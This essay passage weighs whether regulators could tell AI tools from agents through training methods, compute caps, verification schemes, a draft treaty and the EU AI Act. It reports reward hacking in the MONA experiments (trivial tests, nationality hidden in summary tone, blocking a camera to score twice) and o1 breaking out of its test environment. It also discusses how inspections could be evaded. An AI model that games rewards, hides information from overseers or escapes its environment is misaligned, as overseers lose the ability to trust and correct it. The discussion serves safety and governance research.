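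An inspector could still forbid developers to train tools on multi-step records of tool use. That would be easier to check than the history of each file, but it would also affect research and coding assistants, which learn from the same records. A ban on any model trained on an agent's outputs would be far too broad. For example, a company might build a homework tutor by fine-tuning a small model on explanations written by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The ban would cover the tutor because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with agentic RL, even if the tutor's own training data contained no tool calls.

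Copying is less of a problem at the frontier, because a company that wants an agent better than every available teacher has to get the additional ability some other way. Cui and colleagues got their last 7.4 points from agentic RL. Tracing could therefore still constrain a developer trying to build the strongest agent in the world, but it would do little about one willing to be some months behind.

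A model may eventually be able to improve without a stronger teacher. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes a variant in which the same model is both teacher and student, but sees the correct solution only when it scores the tokens as the teacher. For software repairs, those solutions could come from human pull requests, so there would be no outside agent to trace. But the teacher and student give similar probabilities for most tokens, and the differences can be large for words such as "wait" that have more to do with style than with solving the problem.

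## Can a capable tool be trained without agent training?

Regulators could ban agentic RL in the training of tools. Finding it in a tool's training run would then be enough to establish a violation, whatever the company planned to sell. The ban makes sense only if the resulting tools are still worth having. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would not be. The essay predicts that agents will be better than tools at thinking as well as acting, which would make a world that uses only tools a "highly unstable equilibrium". Most of the research Gwern cites predates chatbots, so newer training methods provide a test of the prediction.

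### Why Gwern expects agents to win

Part of the case is economic. A person who approves every action slows the work down, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. If people account for a share $h$ of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than $1/h$ times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person responsible for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system limits it to twice its present speed. Similarly, if a programming job takes 30 minutes to write and 10 to review, an assistant that wrote the code instantly would make the job four times as fast, and any further time savings would have to come from reviewing less.

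People can also become the weak point. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and had the program check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

AI products have developed much as this argument predicts. Claude Code's terminal sessions, for example, now act by default without asking the user. But the argument is about how people use a finished system, and a company can remove the reviewer by changing the harness. The argument therefore explains why customers want agents, not why a good tool would need practice with tool calls.

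Gwern's claim about intelligence, which bears more directly on training, is that a system can learn more from less data if it chooses what to look at next. Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of a given temperature range. Testing at evenly spaced temperatures could take about 1,000 measurements. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes about 10, because each measurement halves the range and $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Gwern applies the same reasoning to many choices, including which parts of an input a network gives most weight to, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and what it tries in the outside world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

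Much of this has come true in ways that a ban on agentic RL would allow. Networks that focus on selected parts of their input are now standard, and R1 learned to reason at length through single-turn RL. The ban would mainly affect the last item on Gwern's list, practice at getting new information from the outside world. That can matter a lot, as Kimi-Dev fixed the SymPy bug only when it could test its own repairs.

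The essay also gives a "trivial proof" that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. Gwern's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is, and it compares the best possible systems rather than those a developer can build on a given budget. Gwern accepts that the agent's way of learning is harder to implement and can need much more computing. The first condition isn't always met either. Kimi K3, with its "excessive proactiveness," hasn't fully learned to leave decisions to the user.

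### Gold medals without tools

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is the best counterexample to Gwern's argument. DeepSeek used only reasoning data for the model's reinforcement learning, and according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model competed without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 35 of 42 points. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, it scored 492 of 600, which would have placed it tenth. Both scores were good enough for gold. It also solved 10 of the 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, enough for second place.

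Speciale did better than the ordinary V3.2, whose training included agent tasks, on all eight reasoning tests DeepSeek used to compare them. The table shows five of these tests, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Test | V3.2 | Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
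| Codeforces (programming, as a rating) | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) |

Speciale's lead doesn't show that agent training made V3.2 worse at reasoning, because DeepSeek also reduced Speciale's penalty for long answers and added data and rewards for mathematical proofs. Across the eight tests, Speciale wrote 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens as V3.2, and the extra length may account for most of its lead.

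The medals also depended on software around the model. For the mathematics problems, Speciale wrote a proof, then graded and revised it until it gave the proof full marks or reached a limit on revisions. For each informatics olympiad problem, DeepSeek generated 500 programs and discarded those that were too long or failed the sample tests. Another model, V3.2-Exp, removed attempts in which Speciale had given up. The contest allows at most 50 submissions per problem, so DeepSeek submitted the 50 programs with the longest reasoning. A computer ran Speciale's code only after the model had finished writing, as in Kimi-Dev's workflow. The system is still a tool by the definitions used here, because the software fixes the order of the steps and the result is a proof or a program for someone to use. However, a rule that banned every loop of model calls would also ban this system.

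Speciale's earlier training is less clear, because DeepSeek doesn't say which checkpoint Speciale's reinforcement learning started from. If it started from the fine-tuned V3.2, Speciale had already been trained on examples generated by the agent specialists. An inspector would have to ask for the checkpoint's history to find out.

Even with that uncertainty, Speciale is good evidence that a developer can train an excellent mathematics tool without agentic RL in the final stage. Olympiad problems suit this kind of training because, unlike a question about last week's court ruling, each one contains all the information needed to solve it.

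### Scientist AI, a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Some researchers want to design AI without agency from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has since continued the work at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. The proposed system has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The paper proposes using it to help human scientists, check AI agents' actions before they are carried out, and help researchers build smarter AI more safely. The paper also argues that the system's predictions could be used to choose experiments, so scientific discovery wouldn't need agents trained by reinforcement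 learning.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. Software first rewrites the training data so that each record is either a direct observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a report that someone said something. An article claiming that a drug works becomes "this author claimed on this date that the drug works", and the model has to estimate whether the claim is true. The aim is for the model to explain what people write without imitating them, since people's writing also expresses their goals.

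Training then brings the model's answers closer to the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given starting assumptions and a fixed dataset. The consequences of the model's answers never affect its training, a property the researchers call "consequence invariance". If a forecast of a bank's collapse would cause a run on the bank, the model can predict the run, but training doesn't reward it for causing or preventing one.

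Ordinary software decides what to release. It asks the model how likely some specified harm $H$ would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it, and compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$
\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}.
$$

If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, Δ is about 0.69. Software with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold that answer.

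The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to be wrong in a coordinated way, and training gives it no push in that direction. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

$$
\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.
$$

Suppose randomly initialized predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

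Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. To give a sense of scale, they imagine a chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error has a 1 percent chance of happening and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network the errors could easily be related, since one mistaken idea about mental health might affect every conversation.

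The proposal would give an inspector several training features to check:

- whether the data separates observations from claims
- whether the dataset stays fixed during a run
- whether the starting weights are new, since the design doesn't start from a pre-trained language model
- whether any reward, update or choice between checkpoints depends on what happened after deployment

The last check is much stricter than a ban on agentic RL. Cursor Tab, one of the clearest examples of a tool in current use, would fail it because Cursor retrains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Bengio and colleagues also want to avoid training chatbots to win people's approval. An inspector could use the check to tell a Scientist AI from nearly every current product, but not to tell today's tools from today's agents.

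Passing all four checks wouldn't guarantee that the deployed system was a tool either. Someone could add software that uses the predictor to forecast the result of each possible action and then takes the best one, much like the main loop that Tallinn suggested to Karnofsky in 2011. The researchers say that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organization is already researching such extensions. According to LawZero's research page, its design limits what the system can do and how far it pursues goals, but not its intelligence. An inspector would have to check the surrounding software to know that those limits were still in place.

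It is also unknown how capable a Scientist AI would be. Unlike Speciale, a capable tool that already exists, Scientist AI is still a detailed proposal. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data loses no information, so the model could in principle predict text as well as an ordinary language model with the same data and computing power. They haven't tested this, and they specify what the rewriting software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, gives practical and theoretical reasons to doubt that the method would work, and predicts that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agents.

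### MONA, rewarding one step at a time

Another approach still has the model practice with tools but changes what it learns from that practice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow, so a model can learn to set up a reward to collect much later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes this incentive.

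If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $T$ is the last step, the two methods train action $a_i$ to maximize different quantities:

$$
\text{ordinary: } r_i+\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j
\qquad\qquad
\text{MONA: } r_i+A_i.
$$

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $A_i$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and the model has no reason to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see.

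In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1.0, and the model's code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 2.0 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favors easy tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests when it trains the test-writing step. That reward is 1.0 either way, so MONA favors neither. In the experiment, the ordinarily trained model learned to write trivial tests. The MONA model earned less reward during training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests.

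A second experiment used loan applications. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model had to summarize each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary. With ordinary training, it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

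The clearest figures come from a grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that the original team released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 percent.

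Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with classifiers trained to recognize good behavior and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly failed at the task. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have had too little practice. The result justifies a proper test of learned overseers but doesn't show that they can't work.

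Farquhar and colleagues describe the systems that MONA trains as agents, and these can still carry out long plans that the overseer approves of, so MONA doesn't produce tools as such. But a tools-only rule based on MONA could allow multi-turn practice with tools while banning rewards for long-run results. A research assistant could then practice searching, with each query scored on whether it looked like a sensible next step.

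An inspector would need to check how many steps ahead the training optimizes and where the approval comes from. The number of steps is usually easy to find in the code. GRPO, for example, would stand out because it uses one final score for a whole trajectory. A developer might describe a whole trajectory as one large step, but Farquhar and colleagues rule this out by ending a step whenever the environment responds in a way the model could react to.

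The source of the approval is harder to check. When the researchers based the approval on how a frozen copy of the model would finish the task, the loan model again hid nationality in its summaries. VinePPO, the credit assignment method for mathematics, also bases its scores for intermediate steps on results, so an inspector who saw a separate score for every step could mistake it for MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. A MONA model is unlikely to discover a strategy that its overseer can't recognize as good, and they doubt it would have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert players before it turned out to be brilliant. A tool trained with MONA would have the same limitation, so its developer would lose some good strategies along with the dangerous ones.

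### Scores with and without tools

The most direct way to measure how much a tool would lose without agent training would be to train two models from the same base with the same amount of compute, one with agentic RL and one without, and have people work with both. The closest available comparison tests a single model with and without tools on the same questions. DeepSeek did this for six models in late 2025, using the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

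| Model | No tools | With search | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7% | 32.0% | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 35.2% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 45.8% | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9% | 44.9% | 21.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 12.5% | 31.8% | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 |

With tools, the average score rose from 23.2 to 38.4 percent. The two models that scored best without tools gained the least, perhaps because they already knew more of the answers. Longer reasoning made up part of the difference, since Speciale scored 30.6 percent without tools, closing about a third of the gap between V3.2's scores without and with search.

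These figures probably overstate how much capability is lost without agentic RL, because they compare having a search engine with not having one. A rule about training wouldn't stop a user from pasting in search results, or a fixed program from running a search before the model answers. The model would probably use the results less skillfully than one that had practiced searching, but it would still have the information. The loss can be small on short tasks, since Kimi-Dev did about equally well as a workflow and as an agent when it had one attempt per bug.

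The loss can also be total. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on scientific tasks in simulated versions of real laboratories, where they can request experiments. For 33 of the tasks, the starting materials lacked the decisive data. When every request for an experiment on these tasks was refused, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller DeepSeek model solved none of them. With the normal budget for experiments, the DeepSeek model solved 6, and at least one of the agents tested solved 28.

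That result is partly due to the researchers' choice of tasks that needed the missing data. The DeepSeek model also graded the reports and simulated the laboratory. But the tasks resemble a lot of scientific work, in which the answer isn't in the files. A tool could suggest an experiment and wait for a scientist to run it, as Karnofsky imagined. That would slow it down more than it would limit its ability, provided it had learned to choose good experiments. Speciale's medals don't show whether a model can learn to choose them well without ever running one, even in simulation, so they leave that part of Gwern's argument unanswered.

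### Is the loss acceptable?

In "Engineering the future", the ninth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that by giving up superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have, and that some of the most capable AI is narrow. In his view, physics already has physicists, and they need better tools. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but says that people can build more powerful AI later if they find a safe way, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

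His estimate is for a looser rule than a ban on agentic RL, because his Tool AI includes products that companies now train with multi-turn practice, such as advanced coding assistants. A developer who had to leave out that practice would lose more than he estimates. The additional loss might be close to zero for mathematics, but it could be substantial for a research assistant that needs to notice a bad search result and try again.

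Others think developers will end up training agents even if they try to build only tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI presented o1 as a reasoning model, not an agent. If training on hard problems alone produces that kind of initiative, leaving out agentic RL won't reliably produce a tool. The example is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, and the model could act only because the testers had given it a computer to use.

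Gwern attributes the instability to competition, so the claim doesn't require models to become agents by themselves. Gwern writes that laws and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". In the programming example, a company whose staff spend 10 minutes reviewing each change can work at most four times as fast as before. A rival that skips the review can go faster still, and if Gwern is right about intelligence, the rival's code may eventually be better too.

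Aguirre and Gwern could both be right, because Aguirre is considering what society would lose if everyone kept to tools, and Gwern is considering what one company would lose if it kept to tools and its rivals did not. A hospital may think the added safety is well worth waiting an extra year for a better diagnostic tool. A software company won't think so if it loses its customers to a rival with agents, so it has good reason to accept a tools-only rule only if it is confident that inspectors would catch a rival breaking it.

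## Would current verification schemes and laws detect the difference?

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with AI agreements, but most test whether a developer carried out the training it declared. An inspector enforcing a tools-only rule also has to decide whether that training makes a permitted tool or a banned agent, which even a completely honest declaration may not settle.

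Suppose a company declares that it is building a search assistant. It starts from a public model that took $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train. It then runs GRPO on 50,000 questions, and in each attempt the model can make up to 60 calls to a public search engine and a program that opens web pages. An attempt earns a reward if its final answer is correct. This agentic RL takes another $5\times10^{22}$ operations. The finished product gives the user a report with links and can't book, buy or send anything, so everything in the declaration is true.

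### Honest but non-compliant

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks. Most of them work at RAND, an American research organization, and they interviewed 18 experts to test their findings. An inspector would need to establish that:

1. the developer did the training it declared, and the declared models and outputs came from it
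2. the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires
3. known data centers did no other large-scale AI work
4. nobody has a large hidden data center

The first, third and fourth checks establish that the declaration is accurate and complete. Only the second deals with a developer who is, in the researchers' phrase, "honest but non-compliant". One of their examples is a company that openly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences, which an inspector can look for once a rule defines them. For the search assistant, the inspector would have an accurate declaration but nothing to compare it with.

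Baker and colleagues do not address how to write good rules, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Their methods apply to any rule that someone can express as measurable properties of models, data and code. One such rule is "No reinforcement learning on attempts that include tool calls", which the search assistant breaks. Before the methods could apply to "No training of autonomous general agents", somebody would have to specify what to measure. The paper's examples of possible rules include safety tests, public disclosure and limits on military models, but none separates tools from agents.

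Secrecy makes the second check even harder. Developers won't let a rival government read their code and data, so the researchers propose running tests on secured computers that might reveal only whether the developer passed. A program on these computers could count tool calls. Judging whether thousands of varied tasks amount to training an agent would probably require an auditor who can explore and follow up on findings, and each intermediate result would reveal more of the developer's secrets. The researchers suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work and then have their memories wiped, but they say it is unclear when such auditors will be reliable enough.

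*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the other main survey of these methods, also concentrates on confirming facts about a training run. It covers three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a safety test used the right model. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticized when it was called the Singularity Institute. They suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only with an approved safety case. Because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough for that, they use the amount of pre-training as a stand-in. They note that agreements may later have to cover post-training, which is the only kind of new training the search assistant gets.

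### What the inspector could learn about the search assistant

The most informative method would use AI chips with security features that let them sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a set of weights. For the search assistant, certificates could link the final weights to the public model, the 50,000 questions and the GRPO code. If the chips had also signed certificates for earlier runs, the inspector could trace a model that a developer had assembled from several specialists. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could defeat the security features on current chips, and replacing 4 million chips of one common type would cost about $120 billion. Perfect certificates would let the inspector see every search the model had practiced, but the inspector would still have to decide whether the run had trained a tool or an agent.

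The inspector could also repeat part of the training. The company would hand over saved copies of the model from different points in the run. The inspector would choose two consecutive copies at random, redo the training between them on trusted computers and check whether the results roughly matched. A company might cheat by ordering the data so that training on it produces weights that were actually made another way. Randomizing the data order prevents this in ordinary training, but Baker and colleagues point out that it doesn't work when the model generates its own data during the run, as in reinforcement learning. They suggest checking how the data was generated instead.

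Web search would add another difficulty, because a search engine may return different pages a month later. The inspector could redo the weight updates from recorded attempts, but could rerun the attempts only if the company had saved the search results. So even confirming a training run is harder for agentic RL than for pre-training. A successful check would show that the recorded searches produced these weights.

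A related test examines the structure of the training code. Baker and colleagues would require every update to have the form

$$
W_{i+1}=W_i+u(g_1,\dots,g_i),\qquad g_i=\nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big).
$$

$W_i$ is the model's weights before update $i$, $X_i$ is a batch of data, $f$ is the model and $L$ is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The gradient $g_i$ shows how small changes to the weights would affect the loss. The update rule $u$ has to be simple, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code, so that a developer can't hide finished weights in it. The researchers note that PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, fits this form. The search assistant would pass this test, as would a mathematics tutor or an agent that runs an office overnight. They differ in their data $X$ and loss $L$, but the test doesn't restrict what the data is about or what the loss rewards.

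Electricity meters and other sensors could show whether the chips had time for a second, secret run. One version of the calculation is

$$
\text{chip-hours explained}=\frac{N}{s\times m},
$$

where $N$ is the declared number of operations, $s$ is the chip's top speed in operations per hour and $m$ is the share of that speed the inspector assumes the chips reached. Take a chip that can do $10^{15}$ operations a second. If $m$ is 30 percent, the search assistant's training explains about 46,000 chip-hours. But if the chips really ran at 10 percent, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, the run took 139,000 chip-hours. An honest company would appear to be hiding 93,000. Baker and colleagues would base the assumed share on similar work, so the inspector would need good figures for training with tools. With those, the sensors could rule out a large secret run,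 but they wouldn't help with classifying the declared one.

Devices on the cables between chips could record samples of the data passing through, but no one has yet solved the problem of telling from such records whether a cluster ran only the declared code. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declaration. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Either device would help the inspector confirm the company's account of the run.

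Cruder measurements, such as power use over time, may show whether chips are training a model or running one. Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse for rules that prohibit specific types of development. The method works especially badly for reinforcement learning, because a model runs in much the same way when it makes practice attempts as when it answers customers. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips more promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside, so they could serve text to users but not join a large training run. Such limits might prevent updates to the search assistant's weights, but they would also prevent updates to a homework tutor's weights.

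Employees may know of plans that the technical records don't show. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any of them might have known what the company meant to sell. A whistleblower could reveal that a "search assistant" was the first stage of an unattended agent. In the example there is no such plan, so interviews would confirm the declaration, but the company could still change its mind a month later.

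All these methods also work only for training above a certain size. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months provide about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 20 times what the search assistant needs. At $2 per chip-hour, the $2.6 million spent on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro would buy 1.3 million chip-hours, less than half as many. The researchers expect that inspectors could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule covering all of it, because a violation could fit into the remaining 10 percent. Agent runs made up 6 percent of the tokens in daVinci-Dev's mid-training, a share small enough to fit.

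### What Aguirre's compute limits would catch

A regulator could avoid classifying the training by limiting computation, which is easier to measure. Aguirre would cap the computation behind any model at $10^{27}$ operations and the speed at which it runs at $10^{20}$ operations per second. Developers would have to report models above $10^{25}$ operations or $10^{18}$ per second. The campaign website Keep the Future Human still lists compute caps among its four main measures.

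His way of counting would close some gaps in a ban on agentic RL. The total for a model includes the original pre-training, any fine-tuning, data preparation and, if the model is distilled, the teacher's training. A developer therefore couldn't reduce the total by downloading a base model or by distilling from a model that had already been through the compute-intensive training.

The search assistant's total would be $4.05\times10^{24}$ operations, about 1/250 of the cap and too low to require a report. If the company then used another $5\times10^{22}$ operations to train the model to work unattended in an office, the total would rise to $4.1\times10^{24}$, which still wouldn't require a report. But the cap would ban a mathematics tool that needed $2\times10^{27}$ operations, even if its developer had used only single-turn RL. It would also ban a small homework tutor distilled from a teacher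 model above the cap, because the teacher's total counts toward the tutor's.

The speed limit of $10^{20}$ operations per second has a similar problem. By Aguirre's rough conversion, that is the output of about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, so the limit would restrict a huge, very fast system but not an agent that works slowly overnight on eight chips.

Aguirre designed these caps mainly to prevent superintelligence, and he acknowledges that computation is a blunt measure, a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He expects that only a quite low cap would prevent dangerous AGI. He therefore adds strict liability and the risk tiers described earlier, which again require judging autonomy. He also admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan,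 or "oracles" that avoid questions about taking action. The search assistant has neither restriction, so it would have a weak claim to the lighter liability he offers for passive systems.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. This draft treaty, written by four researchers at MIRI, would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and cap further training of an existing model at $10^{23}$. Any run above $10^{22}$ would need advance approval, while smaller runs would need neither approval nor a report. "Training run" explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

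The table applies these limits to the search assistant and some of the training described earlier. The $4\times10^{24}$ figure for DeepSeek-R1 is an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The travel planner's figure is an upper bound that assumes its GPUs ran constantly at the full 16-bit speed of an H100.

| Training run | Operations | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A new reasoning model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | $4\times10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
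| Kimi-Dev's mid-training | $6.5\times10^{22}$ | Needs approval |
| The search assistant's agentic RL | $5\times10^{22}$ | Needs approval |
| The travel planner's agentic RL | At most $1.3\times10^{21}$ | No report |
| Kimi-Dev's fine-tuning on agent trajectories | $1.7\times10^{20}$ | No report |

The draft treaty would prohibit a training run that produces a model strong at mathematics but weak at using tools. The smallest run, which turned a repair model into a working agent, would take about three hours on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored. As a tools-only rule, the treaty would therefore have serious flaws in both what it prohibits and what it leaves unmonitored.

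The small runs do less to undermine the treaty's purpose. Kimi-Dev's agent and the travel planner are far from superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues judge that training at this scale probably poses minimal risk with current methods. They also want people to keep using existing AI, which would include agents as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were running only permitted models. The treaty would then let customers keep using coding agents while barring companies from training a large new chatbot.

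The limits would also need regular revision. The draft cites an estimate that the computation required for a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, $10^{22}$ operations would achieve what now takes $2.7\times10^{23}$. To prevent this, the treaty would also restrict research into better ways of training general AI.

If the run needed approval under the draft treaty, the search company would have to submit all its code and data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the company used only techniques on an official whitelist. The draft doesn't say which techniques would be on the list, so whether the search assistant would be allowed depends on what the officials include.

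Officials could leave agentic RL off the list, which would turn this part of the treaty into a ban on a training method. Any new training run above $10^{22}$ operations that used agentic RL would then be illegal, including runs for the search assistant and for research and coding assistants. Existing assistants could stay in use. A developer could still teach agent skills through text prediction and imitation unless the list also restricted the data. Officials could instead exempt search assistants, since the treaty lets the head of its technical body exempt activities considered safe. That official would then have to decide whether the run makes a tool or an agent, and the draft gives no test for this.

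Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they chose to limit it by computation because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a new system's capabilities before training.

### How the EU AI Act treats agents

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, directly takes autonomy and tool use into account. The European Commission's official guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system.

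A model's level of autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate it as posing "systemic risk". The provider of such a model has to manage its risks, including those from autonomous capabilities and use in agents. Regulators can assess these features in a finished model without deciding whether it was trained as a "tool" or an "agent". The search assistant's model uses tools, which would count toward designation even though the product only writes reports.

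The guidance also gives an even broader working description of an agent as something that receives input from its environment and executes actions that may interact with or affect that environment, such as function calls. The search assistant fits this description because it calls a function every time it looks something up, and so does ChatGPT when it uses o3 to find utility data for a forecast. A broad description does limited harm in a law that mainly assigns duties, but a regulator who used it to define a banned class would prohibit many of the tools that Aguirre wants to keep.

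The Act doesn't include the other part of a tools-only rule, a ban on autonomous general agents. It prohibits certain uses, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, whether the system is a tool or an agent. Transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content have applied since August 2026, and further requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028. Providers of models that carry systemic risk under the Act must manage that risk. A company that met all its obligations could still legally sell a general agent that worked unattended for days.

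This may change, since the European Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary. Its AI Office has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security, and will consider new strategies if necessary. Better evaluations would help regulators assess finished models, but would be less useful for predicting what a training run will produce.

### Limits on deployment or capability

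A defender of the tools-only rule could accept all this and propose that regulators let companies train as they like but control deployment. Regulators might approve the search assistant with its search engine and page reader. Adding a payment function, or letting the system start its own projects, would then be a violation. An inspector can see those differences in the harness, and signed records from the chips could show that the deployed model was the approved one.

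Regulators could also limit capability. Of the approaches here, this one comes closest to measuring what the rule is about. Before release, regulators would give the model a wider range of tools and measure how often it finished long office tasks without help. If it succeeded too often, the company couldn't release it. This test would catch an agent trained by any combination of reinforcement learning, imitation and distillation. It would probably allow a model that specialized in mathematics and couldn't run an office, however much computing its training had used.

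Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such tests are still immature. A weak harness can also make a model look much less capable than it is, as GPT-3.5's results on programming problems show. Better research could reduce both problems.

The main weakness is that the test comes after the model exists. Suppose the search assistant fails because it is very good at unattended office work. The company already has the weights, so its staff could connect the model to email and a command line that afternoon, or someone could steal a copy. Scher and colleagues argue that governments therefore have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

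Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to detect the training of a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They warn that checking how people use AI may become impossible as it improves. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether a frontier model has to run on a large scale to be dangerous. Of their six groups of methods, only security features on the chips and devices on the cables between chips might detect small-scale use.

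Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a heavily secured data center and monitoring everything the model does there. That could work for a company that keeps its weights secret, but it can't work for a model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

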